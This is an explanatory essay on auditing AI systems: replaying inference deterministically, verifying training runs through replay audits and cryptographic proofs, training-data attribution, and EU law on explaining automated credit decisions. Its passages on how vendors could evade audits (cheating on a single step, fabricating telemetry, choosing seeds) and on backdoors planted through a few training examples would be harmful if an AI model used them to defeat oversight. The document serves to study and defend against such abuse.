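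An auditor can check a finished answer quickly by feeding the whole text to the model at once, which computes the logits for every position in parallel. Qin and colleagues compared these logits with the ones the model had produced while generating the answer token by token, and this comparison gave their worst results. For Gemma, between 3 and 192 of the 384 pairs matched, depending on the configuration. A mismatch in the last bits usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these modes may be good enough for repeating answers, but an auditor can't treat every mismatch as a sign of tampering. The team also built an engine with a computer-checked proof that such choices don't affect the logits, and its logits matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

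Determinism is also weaker than bitwise reproducibility, which requires the same computation to give the same bits on different hardware. Zhao and colleagues exclude other processors, kernel versions and number formats from their guarantee. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that even the number of GPUs sharing a model can change its outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical bits on three generations of GPU, but only for a model's linear layers.

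### Allowing for rounding

An auditor with different hardware can instead check whether an output is *close enough* to what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed this check in *DiFR* (2025) for customers who rent a model from a cloud company. The company might save money by serving a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits, or its software might have a bug. They mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, in which the server repeatedly failed to pick the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

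Their method relies on the fact that random draws on a computer aren't really random. The program starts from a number called a seed, generates a list of noise values from it, adds a noise value (scaled by the temperature) to each token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Someone with the same seed can generate the same noise. The check then goes as follows:

1. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer to her trusted copy.
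2. At each position she adds the same noise and sees which token her copy would have picked.
3. She subtracts the total for the token in the answer from the total for her copy's choice. If they are the same token, the gap is zero.
4. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs she knows to be honest.

Suppose a verifier's copy of the model gives "refuse" a score of 7.31 and "approve" a score of 7.30, but the original answer contains "approve". Rounding could easily explain this mismatch when the gap is 0.01, but hardly if the gap were 2.

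The team tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999), while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, when honest runs came from different types of GPU, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose one token in a hundred at random from the two most likely. Other ways of combining the gaps helped.

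Karvonen and colleagues' check provides good evidence about a service but weaker evidence about a single output. It relies on many tokens together because even a slightly misconfigured model usually picks the same tokens as the correct one, but a loan recommendation may come down to one word. If "refuse" and "approve" were nearly tied, the check can't show whether rounding, a bug or a dishonest provider decided between them. The auditor would at least learn of the near tie, which the applicant might want to know about.

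Comparing activations is faster. If the provider sends a compressed summary of the model's activations with the answer, the team can detect 4-bit copies from two tokens. But a provider could write any text, run the model over it and send a summary of the resulting activations. The summary would match even though the model didn't generate the text.

Any tolerance that accepts the differences between correct runs also accepts faults of the same size. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, introduced five kinds of small fault into the last stage of a kernel's arithmetic, where it rescales and rounds its results. A suite of standard checks missed four of them in every trial. Each fault changed a result by at most one step of the number format, and two correct kernels can differ by that much.

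### Exact arithmetic with whole numbers

Whole numbers avoid the problem because they add up to the same total in any order, as long as the computer has room for the total. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a program that converts a model's weights to whole numbers once and then runs the model without any floating-point arithmetic. The program looks up the values of curved functions, such as the exponential, in tables prepared in advance.

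Karim compared runs by their hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced logits with the same hash on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. In a larger test in November 2026, three machines together ran GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion weights that was too large for any one of them to hold in memory. The model correctly named the capital of France in a seven-token answer. A single machine that loaded the model piece by piece produced the same tokens, with matching hashes at all 46 layers.

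The shared run took more than ten minutes, and Karim doesn't claim that integer arithmetic is faster than ordinary inference. The program also still depends on batching, now because it scales each group of activations by the largest value in the group, so adding another request can change the scale. A separate scale for each token, or a fixed one, would solve this. Karim has shown identical results on GPUs only for a single matrix multiplication. There is also no procedure yet for catching a server that cheats.

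An integer model also differs slightly from the original. On a 512-token test, the two agreed on the most likely next token at 509 positions. A bank therefore couldn't use the integer version to confirm exactly what its ordinary model had written. The bank would have to make its decisions with the integer version from the start.

A smaller change may be enough for some purposes. Many servers already multiply 8-bit whole numbers and use floating point only to rescale the results. Chen found that two standard kernels for this produced different text on all eight prompts tested. The rescaling caused the difference, so Chen restricted the scales to powers of two, which change a number's exponent but not its digits. The kernels then produced identical text on all eight prompts, at three model sizes up to 14 billion weights, with little change in how well the models predicted text. These tests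 all used one type of GPU.

Cryptography can let someone check a computation without rerunning it or seeing the weights. For Llama-2-70B, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports about 13.9 hours of work per inference, after which anyone can check the proof in 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. The proof covers only five of the computation's 163 chunks. If those five are chosen at random, it would catch a fault confined to one chunk about 3 per cent of the time.

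### What an inference record must hold

Whichever method the auditor uses, she needs to know exactly what the bank ran.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The model's name and version, and a hash of its weights | A provider can change a model and keep its name |
| The full input in order: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's text and any documents the system retrieved | The bank may have revised its lending rules since, and a search may now return different pages |
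| Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | The rerun draws different tokens |
| The inference software, its kernels and the number format | The sums run in a different order or round differently |
| The type and number of processors, and how the server formed its batches | The same |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, result and any error | Nobody can tell what the model learned along the way |
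| The output, token by token | The auditor has nothing to compare |

*BlockLock* (2026) lists similar technical settings that a server must hold constant. Ordinary logs often leave out the content as well. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares several formats for recording agents and finds that none keeps enough structured content to resend the same requests. Its own format keeps the complete messages, tool definitions and settings, and its team has released 10,056 recorded sessions.

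Such a record can be far smaller than a full trace, because a deterministic rerun regenerates every activation. Researchers could then look for a circuit in the very computation that led to the refusal. But the bank also needs access to the weights. If it rents its model and the provider deletes the old version, a hash can identify the missing weights but can't bring them back. (Nor does it show how training produced them.)

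The bank shouldn't be free to choose the seed. Suppose one seed in five would lead the model to refuse an applicant. A loan officer who wanted to refuse her could try ten seeds and have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one refusal, and rerunning the model with that seed would reproduce the refusal exactly. The bank could prevent this by calculating the seed from the application number, using a rule it publishes in advance.

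People could also edit the record itself. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out that a log anyone can edit isn't evidence. A bank could send a hash of each record to an outside body on the day of the decision. It would then have trouble changing the record unnoticed, though a hash can't show that the record was true when the bank made it.

### Agents in a changing world

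Suppose the bank uses an agent that requests the applicant's file from a credit bureau, searches the bank's rules and emails her employer. A month later, the bureau has corrected the file and the employer has replied. If the bank ran the agent again, it would get different information and send a second email.

The usual way to reproduce an agent's output is to replay its surroundings from a record. *AgentRewind* (2026) stores every model call and tool call. To go back to an earlier point, it restores the agent's files and reuses the stored results without contacting the model's provider or running any tools. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) does something similar for groups of agents and also records which events depended on which.

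To verify an agent's output, an auditor has to recompute each model call from its recorded input and take only the tools' results from the record. Playing back the stored responses doesn't show whether the model would have made the same choices. *AgentReplay* (2026) carries out the recorded steps instead of asking the agent to choose them again, which suits its purpose of comparing server speeds but doesn't verify the responses. Even after recomputing the model calls, the auditor has to trust that the bureau sent the file in the record, unless the bureau signed it.

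The record is also not enough once she changes something. If she removes one default to see whether the agent would still refuse, the agent may ask the bureau a new question, and the record will contain no reply. She then needs a working copy of the agent's surroundings. *Trace2Eval* (2026) tries to rebuild such copies for coding agents by rerunning the recorded tool calls, comparing the results with the originals and repairing the files or software where they differ, over several rounds if necessary. This is feasible for a folder of code but not for an employer's inbox.

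### Is there a mathematical limit?

*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) argues that digital computing itself limits what anyone can guarantee. It derives a minimum condition for algorithmic transparency, the requirement that the factors behind an algorithm's decision be visible to legislators, operators, users and the people it affects.

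Boche and colleagues treat a problem as a function *f* of real numbers. A digital computer can't hold most real numbers exactly, so it represents a number *x* by a sequence of fractions in which the *k*th is within 2⁻ᵏ of *x*. Many sequences represent the same number. Boche and colleagues call an implementation transparent if its result depends only on the number, not on which sequence represents it. If two sequences for the same *x* lead to different results, at least one result isn't *f*(*x*), so the program isn't computing *f*. They prove that a digital computer can run a transparent algorithm for *f* if and only if *f* is computable, meaning that one program can turn any representation of any *x* into a representation of *f*(*x*).

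Some simple functions fail this test, including the bank's rule of refusing everybody above 0.5. Suppose an applicant's exact score is 0.5 and the program receives closer and closer approximations to it. At every stage, the program can't rule out a slightly higher score. If it waits until it is certain, it will never answer, and if it answers earlier, it will be wrong about some scores very close to 0.5. Boche and colleagues mainly study inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. They conclude that digital computers can't guarantee trustworthy solutions to these problems as generally as an idealised analog machine could.

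The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from replaying an output, because the bank's computer works with finite data rather than endless sequences of approximations. The applicant's income is a whole number of pounds, a prompt is a finite list of tokens, and every weight has a finite number of digits. Boche and colleagues note that exact computation is possible in principle on whole numbers and fractions. Once the bank has fixed the order and rounding of every step, its network is a finite procedure with one correct result for each input. It meets their condition even if it is opaque, because the condition is only a minimum and doesn't require anyone to understand the procedure.

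The theorem matters more to someone who wants proof that a network solves a problem about real numbers for every possible input, for example that a reconstructed scan is always within a stated distance of the true image. But Boche and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could build their ideal analog machine, since physical noise may prevent exact arithmetic, and even in theory it can't compute logarithms. They also accept that people might reasonably use systems without these guarantees, such as driverless cars that have fewer accidents than human drivers.

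In practice, rounding can decide the outcome wherever a tiny difference in a number can switch the result, as happened with the Feynman completions. To guard against this, a bank could send everyone with a score between 0.49 and 0.51 to a loan officer. This creates two new thresholds, but a rounding error at either of them would affect only who decides the case, not whether the applicant gets her loan.

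### What a successful replay proves

Suppose the bank kept a sealed record, and an auditor reruns the model and gets the same refusal, token for token. She then has strong evidence that this model produces this output when given this input and this seed. It is therefore very unlikely that somebody rewrote the text afterwards or that the provider served a cheaper model. If she removes one default from the input and the answer changes, she also knows that her edit caused the change.

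Reproducing an output exactly could give a false impression of certainty. If a model refuses an applicant with 60 seeds out of 100 and approves her with the other 40, replaying a recorded seed that led to a refusal will still give a refusal every time. The auditor should therefore replay the recorded seed to verify the output, then try other seeds to see how often the model gives the same decision.

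A match also does not show that the refusal was right. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) warns that a model can be repeatable and wrong, and Qin and colleagues say that an engine could meet their definition of determinism by computing the same wrong logits every time. If the applicant was refused because her file contained another customer's defaults, a perfect replay would produce the same refusal.

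## What would it take to reproduce and audit a training run?

A replay can show that certain weights produced a refusal, but not where those weights came from. Suppose the bank bought its language model from a vendor, which says it took an open model, deleted every mention of ethnicity from 50,000 past loan files, and trained the model further on those files. The bank can check every morning that nobody has changed the weights, but it still has only the vendor's word for how they were produced.

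The vendor could publish more. Many developers release a model's weights, and a few, such as the makers of OLMo and Pythia, also release the training data and the recipe (the code and settings). Even that isn't enough to check the claim, because someone who follows the recipe on other hardware gets slightly different weights. The cause is the same rounding differences that affect inference, and training compounds them because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. If the bank repeats the training and gets different weights, it can't tell whether the difference came from rounding or from files the vendor never mentioned. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

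### The same program on two machines

In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) trained a network with 991,041 weights to tell cats from dogs, using 2,000 photographs. When they fixed every random seed and switched on their software's deterministic settings, repeating the training on the same machine gave exactly the same weights.

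The same program, run with the same seeds on a GPU and on an ordinary processor, produced two completely different sets of weights. The two networks were almost equally accurate, at 84.9 and 83.6 per cent, but one classified a chow-chow as a dog with 88 per cent confidence and the other classified it as a cat with 76 per cent confidence. The heat maps meant to explain these answers also differed. Training a second network on two ordinary processors gave similarly different results, and one version classified the chow-chow as a cat with 100 per cent confidence.

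Training caused this, because pretrained networks gave nearly identical answers on all the machines. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich used small, untuned networks, so better ones would probably agree about an ordinary dog. Still, a regulator who retrained a network to check an explanation could easily end up with a different network and a different explanation.

### Open-1B

In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model whose training anyone can check one step at a time. Donaghy and colleagues trained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for 29.5 days. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) had already described a way for a third-party auditor to repeat training despite hardware differences. Gensyn wanted anyone to be able to get the same results, bit for bit, on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or a CPU.

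This required Gensyn's software to add numbers in the same order on every machine, even where another order would be faster on a particular chip. Chips can also differ in how they compute *a* × *b* + *c*. Some round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication, so Gensyn makes every machine round twice. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 as 0.0088 if it rounds once, but as 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61.

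Random numbers caused another problem because an ordinary generator computes each number from its current internal state, so the result depends on how many numbers it has already produced and how the processors shared the work. Open-1B's generator calculates each number directly from the seed and a position, so the five-thousandth weight gets the same starting value regardless of which processor computes it or when.

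The data also had to arrive in the same order. In an ordinary cluster, changing the number of GPUs changes which documents the network trains on together. Gensyn used the seed and the list of files to define a single sequence of numbered windows of text before assigning the windows to GPUs. Each window goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder after dividing the window's number by the number of GPUs. Window 50 goes to GPU 2 when there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 18 when there are 32, but it belongs to the same training step in both cases.

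With all this in place, one machine can repeat the work of the whole cluster. For most of the run, a step consisted of 288 small batches, six for each GPU. The auditor's machine processes them one at a time, doing each GPU's share in turn. For each batch it computes the gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce the error. It adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did: first the six batches from one GPU, then the eight GPUs in one server, then the six servers in pairs. It then updates the weights and compares a hash of the result with the one Gensyn published.

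One H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for all 80,957, at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single server. But Gensyn published a checkpoint (a full copy of the training state) every 100 steps. That divides the run into 810 stretches, so 810 people with one H100 each could check all of it in a day or two. Their separate checks would cover the run without gaps, because each person's last step has to produce the checkpoint the next person started from.

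Reproducibility made training much slower. An optimised version of the same model in PyTorch, a standard program for training networks, ran about five times faster on the same cluster. That comparison excludes hashing, which took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step. Gensyn did most of the multiplication with 8-bit whole numbers, and its reproducible software was about 1.7 times slower still with the usual 16-bit numbers.

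Open-1B also finished with a loss about 0.2 nats higher than the PyTorch version's, which means it gave the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability, taking the geometric average over tokens. The PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers, so the gap could be due to Open-1B's coarser 8-bit arithmetic rather than to the measures that made it reproducible. The slowdown also hurt the model indirectly, by limiting Gensyn to a tenth of the 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9.

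As with a replayed output, a reproduced training run can match the original exactly and still repeat its mistakes. In an earlier run, Donaghy and colleagues found that one of their 8-bit routines was returning zero for a whole group of gradients. If they had missed this, auditors using the same routine would have got the same zeros and confirmed every step.

### Checking ten steps out of two hundred

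Most vendors won't publish everything, and most customers can't repeat everything. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, propose a cheaper audit for someone in the bank's position, who has paid another company to fine-tune a model. It has four stages:

1. The vendor commits to its work as it goes. For every step, it hashes a record of the data used, the state of the training, the loss and how far the weights moved. It saves a checkpoint every few steps.
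2. When training ends, the vendor seals the run by combining these hashes into one and handing it over. It can no longer change any record without the auditor noticing.
3. Only then does the auditor draw some steps at random.
4. For each one, she loads the last checkpoint before it, replays the training up to that step and compares the results with the record.

For the replay, the checkpoint has to include the weights, the training program's running averages of past gradients, the program's place in the data and the state of its random-number generator.

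Suppose *k* of the *N* steps are bad and the auditor draws *s* of them. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the probability that she draws at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

If an auditor draws 10 steps at random from 200, she has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single bad step. If there are five bad steps, she misses them all with probability 190/200 × 189/199 × ... × 186/196 = 0.772, so she has a 22.8 per cent chance of catching at least one. With ten bad steps, the chance rises to 40.9 per cent. Her real chances are somewhat better, because she replays each drawn step from an earlier checkpoint and so also passes through the steps in between. In one set-up with checkpoints five steps apart, this raised the chance of encountering at least one of five skipped updates to 55 per cent.

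A vendor that skips work to save money has to skip a lot of it, so an auditor who checks a modest sample of the steps has a good chance of catching it. Sampling is much weaker against someone who needs to cheat on only one step. In a run of 200 steps, the auditor would have to check 180 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding that one.

Xia and colleagues tried the whole procedure on a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it for 100 steps, planted two false reports and one skipped update, and drew ten steps at random to audit. The first seven passed. The eighth failed because the weights were unchanged in the record but changed in the replay. The audit took about 145 seconds, or 40 per cent as long as the training, even though it stopped at the first failure. Making the training exactly repeatable also slowed it by 13 to 50 per cent for models of this size, depending on text length.

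They then tried to choose steps more cleverly. The auditor can use training telemetry, such as the loss and the size of each update, to rank the steps by how unusual they look. She takes most of her sample from the top 15 per cent and the rest at random. The table shows how many steps she would have to draw for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a bad one in a 100-step run with a smaller model.

| What the vendor did | Steps drawn at random | Steps drawn with telemetry | Change in audit time |
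| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadrupled the learning rate (the size of the updates) in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Quadrupled it in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Skipped 5 updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

None of the skipped updates looked unusual enough to reach the top 15 per cent, so most of the auditor's sample was wasted. Xia and colleagues could calculate these sample sizes only because they knew which steps were bad. A real auditor wouldn't know whether telemetry was helping her, and the vendor supplies it.

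Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, found a more basic limit. They tried to recognise dishonest training from gradient statistics alone, using small networks of up to 500,000 weights. Fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics looked no stranger than honest ones, and only repeating parts of the training exposed them. Telemetry can therefore help an auditor decide where to look, but it can't replace the replay. (Their full check cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the network, mainly because the verifier trained a reference network of her own.)

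### Proofs of training

Replay audits go back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which a trainer logs checkpoints and a verifier repeats some of the updates, tolerating small differences in the results. The log was supposed to prove that the trainer had done the work, because faking one would take at least as much computation as training. Other researchers soon found a counterexample. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then described fakes that needed only a fraction of the computation of earlier ones. It concludes that making the scheme provably robust requires a better understanding of how optimisation works in deep learning.

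Part of the difficulty is deciding how much a rerun may differ from the original. Open-1B and ReplayAudit require identical bits, though ReplayAudit's auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the vendor. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead allows a tolerance on the gradients, set by measuring how much honest runs differ across ten GPUs. None of the attacks tested passed the check, and the system added only 14.3 per cent to the computation. A dishonest change within the tolerance would still pass, so the case for *OVIG* depends on experiments in which such changes were too small to manipulate the model.

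Unlike all these methods, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the vendor to show anyone its data or checkpoints. The vendor publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints of its data and weights that it can't later match to different data or weights. It writes the training as a huge set of equations between whole numbers, then answers random questions that it would almost certainly get wrong if any equation failed. The bank learns only that the declared procedure turned the committed data into these weights.

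Proving that training updates were computed correctly has become faster, but it is still very slow. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs in under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports two to four minutes per fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. This covers only a less computationally demanding kind of fine-tuning in which most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, by Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), claims 17 to 31 seconds per step, but the survey lists the size of their model as unreported, so the figures are hard to compare.

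A vendor can avoid most of this work by proving how the finished model scores on a test, rather than how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses a measure, the vendor commits to its finished weights, and the auditor then reveals the test texts. The vendor proves what score the weights achieve on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. The bank could use this method to compare the model's errors for two groups of applicants without seeing the weights. But the proof doesn't show how the vendor trained the model, and it would miss a backdoor that the test texts didn't trigger.

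*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that combines records with occasional replays. At each step, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, which is much faster than hashing every weight. A change to only a few weights would alter the hash, and a change spread over many weights is easier for a replay to catch. The system also hashes the data and replays about 1 per cent of the steps during training. Anyone with the resulting certificate can ask whether a particular text was part of the training, and the vendor can keep its method secret. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

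In their tests, Liu and Sharma detected altered data almost every time once there was enough of it to affect a model. They spread the alterations evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. If a system replays 1 per cent of steps and has no other evidence, a run must contain about 460 bad steps for the system to have a 99 per cent chance of catching one. The practical version also relies on a small program that runs alongside the training, on the trainer's own computers, and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, an assumption that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't need.

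| Method | What a pass shows | What the checker sees | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-1B | Every step that somebody checked matches the published run exactly | Everything | Training about five times slower, plus the replays |
| ReplayAudit | The steps drawn match the sealed record | The data and checkpoints for those steps | 13 to 50 per cent more training time (7 billion weights), plus the replays |
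| Proof-of-learning | Some updates roughly match the log, which may still be a fake | Logged checkpoints and data | Storage, plus the replays |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The declared procedure turned the committed data into these weights | Nothing else | About 1,000 times the training step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished weights get a stated score on the auditor's test | The score | About two minutes per test (13 billion weights) |
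| Training Witnesses | Large undeclared changes are very unlikely, and a given text was or wasn't used | A certificate | Up to 19 per cent more time (2 billion weights) |

ReplayAudit seems the most practical of these for the bank, because the bank supplied the loan files and so has no reason to keep them from its own auditor. A vendor that trained on other people's private data would need one of the methods that hide that data.

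### Which examples made the difference?

Even a perfect audit wouldn't show the refused applicant which past borrowers had counted against her. Training data attribution is meant to answer that kind of question. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines it as scoring each training example by how much the model's behaviour would change if that example were given more or less weight.

The obvious way to find out is to remove one borrower's file and train the network again, but nobody can afford to do this 50,000 times. An influence function estimates the result from the finished network. Let *L*(*z*) be the loss on example *z* and φ the output we care about. Then

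influence of *z* on φ = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the loss on the example responds to small changes in the weights, and ∇φ describes how the output responds to them. *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves, and so how far the weights would move before the losses on the other examples offset the push.

For example, a model might have a single weight *w*, which it predicts as every borrower's probability of default. Training minimises the average of ½(*w* − *y*)² over 100 borrowers, where *y* is 1 for the 20 who defaulted and 0 for the others, so *w* ends up at 0.2. For one of the defaulters, ∇*L* is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both *H* and ∇φ are 1, so the influence is 0.8. Removing this borrower from the 100 should therefore lower *w* by about 0.8/100, to 0.192. Retraining without the borrower gives 19/99, or 0.1919, which is very close to the estimate.

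For a model the size of Open-1B, *H* would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual test of these approximations, in which researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and check whether the influence scores predict the retrained models' outputs. The same study found that redundant data and distractors make attribution less accurate. Redundancy would be a problem even if *H* could be computed exactly. If 1,000 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them.

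The results for large language models have been discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly on a range of tasks, and suggested that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculation. *Under the Influence* (2026), the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for language model pretraining, warns that a high score may reflect a feature that merely tends to occur with the one of interest. A past borrower might score highly for the applicant's refusal because both had defaulted or because the same broker had filled in both forms, and the bank couldn't tell which from the score alone.

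A training example's influence can also change from one run to the next, since retraining on the same data can produce a different network. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how an example affects the range of models that training might produce. Imagine that ten retrained networks all give a loan applicant a score of 0.6. When one borrower's file is removed from the training data, five of them give her 0.3 and the other five 0.9. Her average score is still 0.6, so an ordinary attribution method would show no influence, yet half of the networks would now approve her loan.

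Researchers disagree about what influence functions measure in this setting. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive them from their own framework without the usual assumption that the loss has a simple bowl shape. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that they match the average influence across runs only under simplified conditions that real training often violates. It adds that a calculation from the final weights ignores when the model saw an example, which matters if a vendor trains a model on general text first and loan files afterwards. Even if the average is right, it doesn't answer the applicant's question, which is about the one network that refused her.

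Even with exact reproducibility, repeating a run like Open-1B's without one document would change more than that document. Open-1B's windows come from a continuous stream of text, so removing a document would shift the boundaries of every window after it, and the new run would differ in thousands of ways unrelated to what the document said. Replacing the document with another of the same length would avoid the shift. Tiny differences can still grow during training, as they did in the German experiment, so several reruns with different replacements would be needed to separate the document's effect from chance.

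### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose the vendor passes every audit, and the bank knows that the model was fine-tuned on the 50,000 loan files and nothing else. If the loan officers who wrote those files were harsher on applicants from certain postcodes, the model will have learned to be harsher too, from the declared data and by the declared method. Deleting every mention of ethnicity won't prevent this if postcode indicates ethnicity. Xia and colleagues accept that ReplayAudit doesn't address harmful data that the vendor has openly committed to.

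An audit establishes which documents a model was trained on. Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit lets people be certain which biases the model may have, but this is too optimistic, because it would take somebody more than 2,000 years to read Open-1B's training data at 250 words a minute. An auditor can search the documents or count things in them, but she has to know what to look for. She may not need to see the documents to do this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a trainer commits to its data and auditors can later request calculations on it. The bank could use something like this to ask how often the files record a refusal in each postcode.

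An honest record of one run also doesn't show how many others the vendor discarded. The vendor could train twenty models with different seeds, keep the one that refuses the fewest of its own customers, and pass an audit of that model. Nguyen and colleagues' system publicly lists every attempt a researcher submits for checking, but researchers can still experiment in private first. The bank could fix the training seed in advance, as with the seed for a single decision.

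Knowing everything that happened in a run doesn't explain why the weights came out as they did, so a network with a complete training history can still be training-opaque. Gensyn's engineers ran into this problem while developing Open-1B. About 2,000 steps into one run, the gradients in the first part of the network began to grow, eventually passing 1,000, though a normal value is below 1. The rest of the network went on training normally. The engineers changed the attention software, the order of the sums, the order of the data and the learning rate, among other things, but the problem remained. It disappeared only when they replaced the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones.

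The engineers eventually found that the network had been adjusting the spacing of its own 8-bit grid, and that the spacing had drifted until it was larger than the weights the grid was supposed to represent. Rounding then turned the weights into noise, which made the gradients even larger. They could have replayed the failure as often as they liked, but they had to experiment to find the cause.

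## What reasons does the law already require?

Unlike Gensyn's engineers, who could experiment on their network to find out what had gone wrong, an applicant refused by a bank depends on what the law makes the bank tell her. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a company automates completely. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this covered the reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system. The EU's highest court settled the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

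### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her credit standing too poor. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor properly explained why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a second court asked what the agency had to tell her.

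According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. She must be able to use that explanation to challenge the decision.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. Under the judgment, neither sending CK the algorithm nor describing every step in detail would be enough. A bank could therefore give an applicant a complete and accurate trace of its network's computation and still break the law.

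The words "actually applied" also rule out a clear account of how a sensible lender might have assessed CK if it doesn't match how the agency's system worked. The Court thus requires an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible, and it is hard to achieve both for a large network. The Court does not require a justification, so a lender that truthfully explains a bad rule has met this duty, and the applicant can then challenge the rule.

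Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Austrian law generally let them refuse access on that ground (under section 4(6) of the data protection act, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The Court ruled out any such general exemption. A company that wants to withhold something must now show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. This review could matter more than the explanation itself, because an authority, unlike CK, can hire specialists to examine a model.

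The right covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. It does not apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, but it probably does if the officer merely passes the score on. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### What would have got her the loan

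The Court suggested one way to meet the duty, which is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. The bank looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have produced the answer she wanted. In a simplified form, if *x* is her data, *x′* an altered version and *f* the network, it solves

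minimise Σ |*x′ⱼ* − *xⱼ*| / *sⱼ*, subject to *f*(*x′*) ≤ 0.5

where *sⱼ* is the typical spread of fact *j* among applicants. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to compare a change in pounds with a change in the number of defaults. Suppose the applicant earns £18,000, and the typical spreads are £5,000 of income and one default.

| Altered file | Size of the change | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
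| Income of £21,000 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Refused |
| One default instead of two | 1.0 | 0.45 | Approved |
| Income of £24,000 | 1.2 | 0.49 | Approved |
| One default and an income of £24,000 | 2.2 | 0.25 | Approved |

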